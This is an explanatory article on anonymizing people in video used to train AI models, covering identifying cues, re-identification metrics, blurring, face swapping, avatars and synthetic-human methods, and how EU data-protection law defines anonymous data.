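# Anonymizing people in video training data, and what models still learn about them

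## What identifies a person in video, and how anonymity is measured

Video anonymization means altering footage so that nobody can tell who appears in it, while keeping enough of the scene for another use, often training AI models.

In a half-minute clip, a woman fits a cable into a gearbox in a factory. Her face is visible when she turns to the next tray, and her hair, build and work jacket are visible throughout. The clip also shows how she walks to the shelf and back. Her badge shows her name, a screen behind her shows the plant and the shift, and two colleagues stand at the next bench. Someone who knows the plant could probably identify her from the bench alone.

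*Sanitization of Visual Multimedia Content* (Abbas and Di Pietro, 2022), a survey of ways to hide sensitive matter in images and video, sorts identifying cues by how unique and permanent they are. Biometric identifiers, such as the face or iris, are both unique and permanent. Soft biometrics, such as height, body shape, age or a scar, are vaguer, and many people may share them. The survey classes clothing, hairstyle, location and identity cards as non-biometric because they are temporary. A jacket can link someone to other clips from the same week, while a face can link them to a photograph from ten years ago.

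Re-identification systems, which match the same person across recordings, use body shape, clothing, hair and gait as well as the face. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems keep working when the face is hidden.

Developers want such clips because they show how people move, handle objects and behave around each other. Chen and colleagues list behaviour analysis, vision from body-worn cameras and the generation of human video among the uses, and they note that owners often withhold this footage because it identifies people. Privacy law also puts strict conditions on it. Dataset builders therefore blur the people, swap their faces, cover them with avatars or replace them with invented people. All of these methods face what Abbas and Di Pietro call the privacy-utility trade-off, because whatever stays visible for the task can also leak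 private information. For example, the hand and arm movements that a robot developer wants from the factory clip also show how one particular woman moves.

### Recognition as a search

Researchers usually test anonymity by trying to break it, and the standard attack is a search. The attacker takes a recording of one person, the query, and looks for that person in a collection of recordings of many people, the gallery. A neural network turns each recording into features, a long list of numbers. According to *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026), the network learns to produce similar features for recordings of the same person and dissimilar features for recordings of different people, and it is normally tested on people who were not in its training data.

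The attacker then ranks the gallery by similarity to the query. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature lists divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With only two features, a query of (3, 4) scores 0.96 against (4, 3) and 0 against (4, −3). Real systems do the same arithmetic with hundreds of features.

Suppose the gallery holds ten clips, two each of five workers, and the attacker runs one search per worker. An invented set of results might look like this:

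| Query | Positions of the two right clips | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1st and 4th | (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Worker 2 | 1st and 2nd | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.00 |
| Worker 3 | 2nd and 3rd | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |
| Worker 4 | 3rd and 6th | (1/3 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.33 |
| Worker 5 | 5th and 10th | (1/5 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.20 |

Rank-1 is the share of searches in which the top match is the right person. Here that is two of five, or 40%. Mean average precision, or mAP, takes account of the whole list. At each position where a right clip turns up, one works out what fraction of the list so far is right, averages those fractions for the query, and then averages over all queries. The five values above give an mAP of 57%. (Object detection uses a related score of the same name.)

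Rank-1 and mAP are hard to interpret without their chance levels. An attacker guessing at random among N equally represented people gets a Rank-1 of 1/N. With five workers that is 20%, so the 40% above is only twice chance, whereas 40% in a gallery of 1,000 workers would be 400 times chance. For mAP, the chance level also depends on the number of clips. Shuffling these ten at random gives about 37% on average, so the 57% above is only about 20 percentage points better than chance.

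The score on unaltered footage matters as much. Chen and colleagues ran a standard re-identification network on two sets of original video, each with about 50 people. When the query and the gallery came from the same moments, the network's top match was always the right person, a Rank-1 score of 100%. This search is easy because pose, viewpoint and background all match. They then took queries from the first 40% of each clip and the gallery from the last 40%. Rank-1 fell only to 95% on third-person footage, but it fell to 29.4% on museum footage from a visitor's camera glasses. A low score on anonymized museum video therefore has to be compared with 29.4%, because most of the drop from 100% comes from the difficulty of the footage.

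Studies also differ in what the attacker holds. Chen and colleagues use an original clip to search a gallery of anonymized ones, while Bharadwaj and colleagues use an anonymized clip to search the originals. Attacking systems also rely on different cues. A network that relies on clothing may fail where clothes-changing re-identification succeeds, because the latter trains systems to ignore clothing and use body shape, hair and face. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk or move, often from the silhouette alone. An anonymization method can defeat one of these systems and have little effect on another, so a single score measures protection against only one kind of attack.

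Both teams use off-the-shelf attackers, which are recognition systems that haven't been trained on anonymized footage. An adaptive attacker trains on anonymized examples to learn to defeat the anonymization. Bharadwaj and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their claim, and Chen and colleagues name them as the next step. Their scores measure only how well existing tools perform, and a determined attacker might do better.

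### Usefulness after anonymization

Utility is how well anonymized video still serves the task it was collected for. One can measure it by comparing the altered clip with the original, for instance by checking whether the pose and background survive. For training data, a more direct test is to train a model on the altered video. Bharadwaj and colleagues anonymize only the training videos, then test the trained model on unaltered ones. This matches how a factory model would be used, since it would be trained on video of altered workers and later applied to real ones.

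Many video models begin with pre-training, a general round of training on a large collection of videos, before they are adapted to a task. Pre-training produces a network that turns video into features, which researchers usually evaluate in one of two ways. In linear probing, they freeze the network and train only a simple classifier on top. If the classifier can tell "tightening a bolt" from "loosening a bolt", the features already contained that distinction in an easily readable form. In fine-tuning, they retrain the whole network on the new task. Fine-tuning usually gives better results, but it can hide damage from anonymization, because the new training data may supply what the pre-training lacked.

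Researchers can also use probing to study privacy by training the same simple classifier to predict a person's identity or sex instead of an action.

### Three aims that get confused

A builder who calls a dataset anonymous may have any of three aims in mind.

Bharadwaj and colleagues claim only one kind of privacy, unlinkability, which means that an attacker given the altered factory clip should be unable to match it to the woman who was filmed. The replacement woman may be about the same age and wear the same sort of jacket, as long as nobody can link her to the real one.

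Researchers working on privacy-preserving action recognition often aim to make a person's attributes unreadable. In one of their benchmarks, annotators label whether attributes such as face, skin colour, gender and nudity are visible in each video. Researchers then train a recognizer to predict those labels from the anonymized videos, and a lower score counts as better privacy. Bharadwaj and colleagues reject this test for methods that replace people with realistic invented ones, arguing that any attributes still visible belong to the invented person.

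That argument holds only if the invented person's attributes are independent of the original's. Chen and colleagues checked this for several methods, using a vision-language model to label gender, age group, hair and clothing colours before and after anonymization. With ReGenHuman, a 2026 system that regenerates the whole body, 79.2% of the labels stayed the same on one dataset, compared with 44.6% expected by chance. Anyone who knows how such a system behaves can therefore make a fair guess about the original person's attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method, StablePrivacy, also carries over some clothing type and colour. Detectable attributes are therefore not quite as harmless as their argument implies.

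Anonymity can mean that **the trained model cannot recognize people**, but removing every identity from the training data does not ensure this. Bharadwaj and colleagues anonymized a large pedestrian dataset and trained a re-identification network on the result, which reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 40.5% on real pedestrians. When an off-the-shelf network tried to match the anonymized pedestrians to the originals, the mAP was 20.4%. Anonymization made the people in the footage harder to identify, but a model trained on that footage still learned to tell real strangers apart. The team reasonably counts the 40.5% as utility, since re-identification was the task, but someone who wanted a model unable to track people would count it as a failure.

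### What "anonymous" means in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not apply to anonymous data. The most detailed recent official interpretation of "anonymous" is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

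A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In the EDPB's example of a street camera, many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but if only one person does both, that description identifies them. On a factory floor, "the left-handed one at the third bench" might be enough to identify someone.

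Under the legal test, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account cost, time, access to other information, and available or reasonably foreseeable technology. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. The EDPB reads "means" broadly, so if the holder of a dataset could easily hire a firm to re-identify people, the firm's skills count as the holder's. The board warns builders against arguing that nobody would have a motive to re-identify people, and it does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one. A licence that forbids re-identification can supplement good anonymization but not replace it.

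To apply the test, the EDPB updates three criteria that EU regulators set out in 2014: singling out, linking and inference.

- *No Record Isolation* asks whether the data contains a combination of values unique to one individual. A record can include all the images of one person, so half a minute of video, with hundreds of frames of posture and movement, will very often be unique.
- *No Linkage* asks whether a record can be connected, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. This definition comes from Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary. Re-identification searches come closest to measuring it.
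- *No Inference* asks whether someone can draw a conclusion about a particular individual that could affect that person's rights or interests and that depends on the data, as opposed to general knowledge. That the woman worked a certain night shift would be one.

Data is anonymous if it passes all three tests. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the builder has to check further, particularly whether the unique record or the link leads to an actual person.

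Laboratory scores fit this test badly. Rank-1 is an average, whereas the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. With one search for each of 1,000 workers, a Rank-1 of 2% still means twenty correct matches. Whether those twenty people are identifiable depends on whether the attacker can tell the correct matches from the 980 wrong ones, which Rank-1 does not measure. The board gives a similar case, in which an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot know which employee it is, and concludes that the analyst's technique is not effective enough to count. People who stand out are the most likely to be identified. Bharadwaj and colleagues make the same point about leftover clothing colour, which identifies someone only if nobody else in the dataset wears it. They add that there is no agreed threshold below which a retrieval score is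 safe, and they do not claim that their method complies with the law.

The criteria also apply to trained models, since someone might prompt a model into revealing facts about a person in its training data. To test whether a conclusion about a person comes from her data, the EDPB suggests comparing the model with a version trained without that data. If both give the same answer, the answer reflects the population at large. By that reasoning, a model that has only learned to recognize people outside its training data has not exposed the people in it. The third aim is therefore largely separate from whether the training data was anonymous.

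The main authority on whose means of identification count is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's highest court decided in September 2025. The Court held that pseudonymized data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may be personal for the body that can reverse the process but not for a recipient who cannot. The case did not involve video. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form, without having told the people concerned. The Court also held that the duty to inform people about recipients applies from the moment of collection and from the collector's point of view, whether or not the data is later personal for the recipient.

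Suppose the factory keeps its original video and gives a model developer a version with invented workers in place of the real ones. The footage remains personal data for the factory, which has to tell its staff about the developer at the outset. It could be anonymous for the developer, provided the developer has no likely way to get the originals or to reach someone who could recognize the workers. For a contractor who labels the clips on the factory's behalf, the footage is still personal data, because the EDPB judges a contractor's data from the client's position. If the developer publishes the dataset, its anonymity also depends on whether anyone who can download it could identify the workers, including the woman's colleagues, who know the benches and the shifts.

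The GDPR's definition of personal data may change, but for now the existing one applies, as interpreted in the Court's ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR so that data that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its position, and in mid-November Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

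## How blurring, face swapping, avatars and synthetic humans work

Almost every way of hiding the woman in the factory clip begins with finding her in each frame. A detector draws a box around her face or body, or a segmentation network marks the exact pixels that belong to her. The marked pixels form a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the person is and a 0 everywhere else. A tracker then links the masks across frames, so the software treats the woman at the shelf and the woman at the bench as the same person. The methods differ in what they put inside the mask.

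Detection errors affect all of these methods. Half a minute of video at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, so a detector that finds the woman in 99.5% of them still misses her in four or five. One of those frames may be enough to recognize her. According to Chen and colleagues, trackers tend to lose people when the camera moves fast or something blocks the view. Their anonymization method, MOSAIC, fills gaps of up to 20 frames. It takes the woman's outlines from just before and just after the gap, moves both along the straight line between the two positions, and blends their shapes. It also widens every mask by six pixels to cover edges the mask missed. *BLANKET* (Hadera, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious fallback, which obscures the entire frame when the face detector fails.

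Detectors also mistake other things for people. MOSAIC's detector marks paintings, sculptures and shadows as people, which is a problem in museum footage. A vision-language model checks each candidate and labels it a real person, an artwork, a shadow or uncertain. MOSAIC also anonymizes the uncertain candidates, because hiding a bit of background unnecessarily is less harmful than exposing someone's identity.

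### Blurring, pixelation and masking

The simplest methods filter the pixels inside the mask and leave the rest of the frame alone. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

so a larger σ spreads the average over a wider area. Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026), in *ReGenHuman*, used a σ of 30 pixels and a window 51 pixels across when they blurred people for comparison with their own method. At that strength, eyelashes and the name on a badge disappear. The colours of the hair and jacket survive, because the average of a blue area is still blue, and so does the rough shape of the body.

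For pixelation, the same team shrank each 832 by 480 pixel frame to a grid of 30 by 30 cells and enlarged it again, so each cell became a block about 28 pixels wide and 16 high. A woman 200 pixels tall and 60 wide becomes roughly a dozen rows of two or three blocks, which might run from dark brown through blue to grey. Nobody could make out her face, but a program can still compare the blocks' colours. The blocks also sample slightly different parts of her as she moves, so a whole clip contains more detail than any single frame.

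Masking paints over the person with one colour. If I is the original frame and M the mask, the blacked-out frame is

O = I × (1 − M)

calculated pixel by pixel. Inside the mask, 1 − M is 0 and everything disappears. The edge of the black shape remains, and over half a minute it shows the woman's build, her posture and her walk. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, also tried a variant based on encryption. They scrambled each frame of a surveillance video with a standard cipher and copied the scrambled pixels into the outlines of the people. The people turn into noise, but noise with the same outline.

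Anyone can check the results of these methods, because a reviewer can see that a black shape contains no face. The methods fail in two main ways. The mask may miss part or all of the person, as it does in frames Abdulaziz and Bondarev show from an arson video. The filter may also remove too little. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that learned models can reverse blurring and pixelation, and filtering only the face leaves everything else visible. EgoBlur, Meta's tool for recordings from camera glasses, blurs only the faces of the people it finds. In the factory clip, it would leave the woman's hair, jacket, badge and walk visible.

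### Face swapping

Face swapping replaces a person's face with another but keeps the original expression and head pose. The new face can be computer-generated, so no real person's face is needed. In *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, Muştu and Ekenel (2025) picked one face at random for each video from a set of 5,000 synthetic ones. In every frame, software detects the original face, aligns it to a standard position and passes it to the swapper with the synthetic face.

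Swappers work in different ways. SimSwap, one of the four that the pair tested, encodes the face in the frame as features, mixes in the identity of the invented face, and decodes the result into an image. It is trained to keep the other features close to those of the original frame, which preserves the expression and gaze direction.

A randomly chosen face may not fit the person in the video. Hadera and colleagues work with videos of babies, on whom an adult's face would look absurd, so their method, BLANKET, generates a suitable face from the video itself. It takes the first frame in which it detects a face, locates 98 points on that face, and masks the area they enclose. Stable Diffusion then fills in that area. It is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The text "a face of a baby" and the geometry of the original face guide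 the process. A face swapper then applies the new face to every frame.

In this method, the noise setting controls how different the new face is. A lot of noise often causes visible defects, while too little produces a face close to the real one. The new face also has to suit the head around it, so the team tries to keep the sex and race the same and the proportions similar.

Face swapping is steadier than generating a face separately for each frame because the swapper receives the same invented identity for all 900 frames. Only the pose, expression and lighting change, and those come from the video. A frame-by-frame generator starts afresh each time, so a small change in light or angle can produce a different face.

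Muştu and Ekenel measured this on the first 64 frames of each of 1,000 videos. They used a face-recognition network to turn every face into features and calculated the distance between consecutive frames:

| Video | Mean distance between consecutive faces |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 |
| SimSwap (swapper) | 0.17 |
| FaceDancer (swapper) | 0.20 |
| E4S (swapper) | 0.38 |
| REFace (swapper) | 0.54 |
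| FAMS (frame by frame) | 0.88 |
| G2Face (frame by frame) | 1.10 |

All four face swappers produced steadier faces than either frame-by-frame method. Two produced faces even steadier than the real ones, presumably because a fixed identity removes some of the natural variation in how a face registers from moment to moment.

A steady face can still be recognizable. Searches using FaceDancer's output found the original person 44% of the time, compared with 2% for REFace, which distorted the faces more. Swapped faces can stay recognizable partly because a swap changes little of the face's geometry. Hadera and colleagues say that BLANKET alters only the inside of the face and that the facial landmarks it keeps carry information about identity. About 40 people rated how much BLANKET had changed the babies' identities, from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different), and the average was 2.5.

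*NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) anonymizes single photographs without erasing the face. Kung and colleagues point out that methods that erase a face and fill the hole also erase the gaze and expression. Marking the positions of the eyes and mouth beforehand can restore some of this, but the markings are often unreliable. NullFace runs a diffusion model backwards to recover the noise from which the model would rebuild the photograph, then rebuilds it while steering away from the person's identity. To do this, a face-recognition network turns the face into a feature list e, and the diffusion model receives −λe as the identity to generate. A larger λ makes the new face less similar to the original.

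NullFace has no mechanism for keeping the new face steady across a video. It also calculates the new identity from the old one by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knew the rule could in principle use it to search for the original.

### Avatar replacement

An avatar covers the whole body with an obviously artificial figure. Abdulaziz and Bondarev built one version of their dataset, AUCF-Crime, this way, from surveillance videos of robberies, assaults and other incidents. The key component is DensePose, a network that maps a photographed body onto a standard body surface. For each pixel of a person, it predicts a number for the body part and two coordinates, U and V, for the position on that part, much like longitude and latitude on a globe.

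The avatar's appearance comes from a texture, a flat picture with a colour for every position on every body part. For each pixel of the woman, the program looks up the predicted position in the texture and paints the pixel that colour. A pixel in the middle of her left forearm gets the colour of the middle of the avatar's left forearm, wherever the arm is in the frame. Everyone in the video gets the same texture. The viewer can still see limbs, poses and actions, but not the face or the colour of the clothes.

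The painted figure fills the same pixels as the real body, so it has the same outline. It covers only what DensePose labels as body, so hair, a bag or the hem of a loose coat can stick out. In *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025) compared 11 methods on still images. They found that avatars left traces of the original bodies because the segmentation was poor and the avatars did not line up exactly with the people. Varied clothing made this worse.

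The same comparison included 3D avatars. To make one, a program fits a 3D body model to the person in each frame. A widely used model called SMPL describes a body with about ten numbers for its shape and a set of joint angles for its pose. A builder can discard the shape numbers and use the joint angles to draw a standard body in the same pose. Unlike a painted texture, this discards the woman's build. However, the standard body won't cover exactly the same pixels as she did. If it is slimmer, her edges show around it unless the builder first removes her and fills in the background. The same thing happens if the fit is slightly off, for instance if the avatar's arm is to one side of hers.

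### Synthetic-human overlays

A synthetic-human overlay replaces the woman with a realistic person who doesn't exist. The generator needs some information about the original, called the conditioning signal, to make the new person hold the cable and walk to the shelf. The methods below differ mainly in what this signal includes and in how they keep the new person consistent over time.

Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth published **DeepPrivacy2** in 2023, and it has become the usual baseline. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In each frame, the program detects the people, predicts a body-surface map similar to DensePose's, and erases their pixels. The generator then fills each hole with a new person who matches the map and the surroundings. Overlapping people are harder to replace,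 as Bharadwaj and colleagues describe, because the program has to paste them in one at a time and in the right order.

No information passes from one frame to the next, so the new person's face and clothes can change many times a second. Hadera and colleagues measured how much the face features varied within each video of a baby. The variance was 0.016 in the original videos, 0.025 after BLANKET and 0.051 after DeepPrivacy2. Abdulaziz and Bondarev left synthetic people out of AUCF-Crime because of this kind of flicker. The generator can also ignore the setting. In one clip that Chen and colleagues show, it replaced people's historical costumes with modern clothes.

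**StablePrivacy**, the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, builds on Stable Diffusion. It first compresses each frame into a smaller grid of numbers, x₀, and then makes two noisy copies of it by the formula

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise). One copy gets a noise strength of 0.9 and the other 0.3. If the model started from the lightly noised copy, it would more or less restore the real woman. It therefore starts from the heavily noised one, which leaves it free to invent somebody else.

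The lightly noised copy supplies structure through the network's attention layers. In an attention layer, each patch of the image produces a query, compares it with the keys of other patches, and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. At one coarse layer, where each patch corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, StablePrivacy keeps the queries of the new image but takes the keys and values from the lightly noised original. A patch where the new head is forming thus draws on the head in the original frame. This helps the new person match the lighting and style of the video, but it also carries over some clothing type and colour.

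An add-on network called ControlNet gives the model a stick figure of the woman's pose. A memory bank stores the keys, values and attention outputs of the previous frame. The current frame attends to these as well as to its own, so the new jacket tends to look the same from frame to frame. The bank stores only one earlier frame, so consistency over a long clip depends on each frame resembling the one before.

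For the background, StablePrivacy blends during generation instead of pasting a finished figure onto the scene. After each denoising step it restores the original outside the mask:

x = M · x_new + (1 − M) · x_original

This gives cleaner edges, but any part of the woman that the mask misses, such as her hand, stays in the video unchanged.

StablePrivacy uses the same text prompt for everyone, a request for a clear full-body photo of a person, so the prompt doesn't describe the woman. But a builder also can't choose who replaces her. The noise levels determine what stays the same and what changes.

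**ReGenHuman** avoids starting from the original body at all. Its authors, Sun and colleagues, summarize the approach as "regenerate, don't edit". For each clip, existing networks extract four things:

- a mask of every person
- a stick figure of each pose
- a depth map, which gives the distance of each point from the camera
- a detailed caption (some datasets already include one, and a vision-language model writes the rest)

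The program combines the first three into a conditioning video. For every pixel of every frame, the formula is

c = S · P + (1 − S) · [M · g + (1 − M) · B]

Here M is the mask, g is a medium grey, P is the drawn stick figure, S is 1 where the stick figure has a line and 0 elsewhere, and B is the background. Each person becomes a flat grey shape with a coloured skeleton on top. The grey also covers the depth map inside the outline, which would otherwise show the relief of the face or body.

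In one version, StructHuman, B is the original frame, so the bench and the screens stay visible. The team intends it for places where the background contains no private information, which would rule out the factory clip. In the other version, StructAll, B is the depth map, so the generator also has to invent the surfaces and the text on the screens.

A video diffusion model then turns the conditioning video and the caption into a new clip. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model for this on 7,500 clips of people handling objects. The model generates all 49 frames of a clip together, which keeps the new person consistent, and takes two to three minutes per clip on one graphics card. The team also tested it with less input. It put people in the wrong poses when given only depth, lost the geometry of the scene when given only pose, and produced worse images that matched the original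 less closely when the caption was vague. The method therefore needs several kinds of information about the original video, and each could reveal something about the person in it.

It also has the usual weaknesses of a generator. In medical footage, it showed a nurse putting on a mask while already wearing one, and it failed to draw a stethoscope. For a prison scene, it made the prisoners Black men and the warden a white man, although the caption didn't mention race. Training a model on such footage would also train it on that stereotype.

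**MOSAIC** uses the same underlying video generator as ReGenHuman, but it decides in advance who the new person should be. Chen and colleagues argue that without such a plan a generator tends to reproduce the original's appearance from whatever it can pick up in the context. A vision-language model describes four frames of the clip and extracts the main person's gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing. A fixed set of rules then moves every attribute to a different value:

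| Attribute | Rule | Possible result for a slim young woman in a work jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female becomes male, anything else becomes female | Male |
| Age | Young becomes middle-aged or elderly, and the reverse | Elderly |
| Build | Slim or average becomes large, muscular or athletic, and the reverse | Muscular |
| Skin tone | Any category except the original | Olive |
| Clothing | Random choice from ten outfits | Vintage flannel shirt |

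The prompt describes this new person, includes an instruction to keep the action and the scene, and briefly summarizes what happens. The generator also receives the original video with all the people greyed out. It takes the pose and movement from the changing outline of the grey area, since it has no stick figure to follow. It produces up to 81 frames together, which takes about seven minutes on a large graphics card.

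The original person's outline limits how much the prompt can change. A large, muscular man doesn't fit into the silhouette of a slim woman, so the generated person often keeps the original's apparent sex. In one clip, two women got new faces and clothes but still looked like women. The scene summary also sometimes repeats an attribute that the prompt was supposed to change.

The rules can reveal information about the real person, because they make the new person depend on the original. If the gender rule worked perfectly, anyone who knew it could tell from the invented man that the real person was a woman. The clothing rule is safer, because the program picks the outfit from a fixed list regardless of what the real person wore.

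### Human removal

Removal takes the person out of the scene. The program widens the mask, deletes everything inside it, and fills the hole by inpainting, which Hadera and colleagues define as filling in missing parts so that an observer unaware of the change would not notice it. This is easier in video than in a photograph because the background may be visible in other frames. When the woman walks to the shelf, the camera records the wall that was behind her, and the program can copy that wall into the earlier frames. If she sits in front of a cabinet for the whole clip, a model has to generate the part she hides.

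Removal erases her face, clothes, build and movements, along with the action. In the clip, the cable would either vanish with her or drift into the gearbox by itself. Removal therefore suits models that need to learn about places and objects, but is useless to a robot developer who wants to see how hands fit a cable. It typically fails by leaving behind traces outside her outline, such as a shadow on the floor or a reflection in a glass door. The screen showing the plant and the shift also remains, so a colleague could still work out whose bench it is.

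### What "private by construction" guarantees

Sun and colleagues claim more for ReGenHuman than good test results. They call it anonymous by construction, because the original human pixels have no path to the output. This follows from the formula. To see what the conditioning video contains inside the mask, multiply it by M. Since M is always 0 or 1, the background term M · (1 − M) · B is zero, which leaves

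M · c = M · [S · P + (1 − S) · g]

Inside the mask there is only the stick figure and the grey. It contains no pixels from frame B, and so none from the woman's face, skin or jacket. This is correct as a statement about pixels, and it is stronger than anything one can say for StablePrivacy, which starts from a noised copy of the real person.

It assumes the mask covers her completely. At any pixel of her body where M is wrongly 0, StructHuman copies the original frame into the conditioning video. StructAll copies only the depth there, so it reveals some of her shape but no colours or printed text.

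A larger gap is that the stick figure, the mask and the caption all come from the original video. The pose is a measurement of the woman in that video, although the authors write that the human region depends on the pose and not on the video. The pose records her limb proportions and how she moves, and the authors acknowledge that reusing it unchanged preserves her gait. The inside of the grey mask is blank, but its edge follows the outline of her shoulders, hips and hair.

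The caption strongly affects what person the generator produces, even though it does not appear in the formula. When the team changed "a young woman" to "a young man" or "an elderly woman", the generator replaced the person and left the scene much the same. An accurate caption of the factory clip would therefore tend to produce a woman who resembles the real one in the ways the caption mentions.

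This would help explain why so many attribute labels survived ReGenHuman in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The colour of the upper clothing stayed the same in 71% of the third-person clips, against 30% expected by chance, and the hair label in 81%, against 37%. A grey shape and a stick figure can't convey the colour of a jacket, so that information most likely came from the caption, and perhaps also from pixels at the edges of poor masks. An experiment with MOSAIC also suggests that a text description can pass on identifying details. When the team replaced the invented description in the prompt with the person's real attributes, a clothes-changing re-identification system found the right person in 24% of searches instead of 16%.

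One can state what the design does guarantee more exactly. The output is a function of the conditioning video, the caption and random noise:

output = G(c, caption, noise)

The output can't reveal more about the woman than those inputs do, unless she was in the generator G's training data. The team could not rule out that some generated people resemble individuals in that data. Sun and colleagues suggest that privacy professionals could inspect the conditioning inputs, and an auditor could delete "red-haired" from a caption before generating anything. But the argument doesn't quantify how much the remaining inputs reveal.

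An older method did come with a number. In 2005 Elaine Newton, Latanya Sweeney and Bradley Malin proposed k-Same, an algorithm for sets of face photographs with one photograph per person. It sorts the faces into groups of k similar ones and replaces every face in a group with the group's average:

new face = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / k

All k people now have the same picture. Someone who has only that picture can do no better than guess which of them it belongs to, with a 1 in k chance of being right, or 10% when k = 10. This limit applies to every recognition system, including future ones and ones trained on averaged faces. Tests of ReGenHuman, by contrast, cover only attacks that someone has tried.

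The guarantee is narrow, though, and video breaks it easily. Suppose a program averages the faces in each frame separately. In one frame it groups the woman with Anna and Beth, and in the next with Carla and Dina. An attacker who can reconstruct both groups can identify her, because she is the only person in both. To prevent this, the program would have to keep the same group for the whole clip and average faces that are turning and talking at different moments. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the face. If just one of the ten people works the shift shown on the screen, the averaged face doesn't hide who she is. If all ten are women over fifty, the average reveals that about each of them.

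Extending k-Same to the whole person would mean giving k workers the same outline, movements and description, which would destroy the differences in movement that make the footage worth having. A builder can remove some of the inputs with little loss, for instance by using one caption for everyone, as StablePrivacy does with its prompt. The pose and outline can't be removed so easily, and how much they reveal has to be measured.

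### What each method keeps

The table assumes that the mask covers the person completely. Where it doesn't, most of the methods leave part of the original person in the video.

| Method | Face | Hair and clothing | Outline and build | Pose and movement | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face blurring | Rough colours | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Whole-body blurring or pixelation | Rough colours | Rough colours | Roughly kept | Roughly kept | Kept |
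| Whole-body masking | Removed | Removed | Outline kept | Visible in the outline | Kept |
| Face swapping | New, with the original expression | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Avatar, painted texture | Artificial | Artificial, with possible remnants at the edges | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Avatar, standard 3D body | Artificial | Artificial, with possible remnants at the edges | Replaced | Joint angles kept | Kept, with gaps to fill |
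| DeepPrivacy2 | New in each frame | New in each frame | Largely kept | Kept | Kept |
| StablePrivacy | New | New, with some original type and colour | Largely kept | Kept | Kept |
| ReGenHuman (StructHuman) | New | Follows the caption | Outline kept | Kept | Closely reproduced |
| ReGenHuman (StructAll) | New | Follows the caption | Outline kept | Kept | Regenerated from depth |
| MOSAIC | New | New, chosen by rule | Outline kept | Follows the outline | Closely reproduced |
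| Human removal | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept, with the gap filled in |

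## Re-identification tests with standard recognition systems

### Hiding only the face

In one of the earliest tests of face blurring, *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues blurred the faces in five collections of pedestrian photographs and ran six re-identification systems on them. By their averages, blurring lowered mAP from 58.1% to 56.7% and Rank-1 from 66.7% to 65.5%. (The individual results in the paper average to lower mAP values, about 52.9% and 51.6%, but the drop is nearly the same.) The team wanted re-identification to keep working, and concluded that owners could safely anonymize such collections by blurring faces, since researchers would lose almost nothing. But the small drop also means that anyone with another photograph of the pedestrians could find them almost as often as before.

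Hiding the faces more thoroughly made little difference. On one collection, the best system's Rank-1 accuracy was 95.5% with the original photographs and 94.6% with every detected face painted black. Those photographs are only about 64 by 128 pixels, so a face covers very few pixels, and the systems probably relied on clothing and build even when faces were visible. The face detector also missed about one face in ten in three of the five collections.

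Recent video shows faces in far more detail than older video, but hiding them still leaves the rest of the person visible. In the MOSAIC evaluation by Chen and colleagues, a face recognizer found the right clip in 98.4% of searches on the original footage and 22.4% after DeepPrivacy2 replaced only the faces. A re-identification network that uses the whole person scored 97.5% on the same face-swapped clips.

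Replacing a face doesn't always stop face recognition either. Muştu and Ekenel stored the original faces of 889 people and searched them with faces from anonymized videos. The search found the right person 2% of the time for REFace, 7% for E4S, 14% for SimSwap and 44% for FaceDancer. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even REFace's result is roughly twenty times chance. FAMS, a tool built specifically for anonymizing faces, did worst, at 98.8%.

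The pair suspect that image resolution caused this failure. That is plausible, because Sun and colleagues got a very different result when they ran FAMS on other videos. Both teams used ArcFace, a common face recognizer, but the average cosine similarity between original and altered faces was 0.60 in the pair's test and 0.09 in Sun and colleagues' test.

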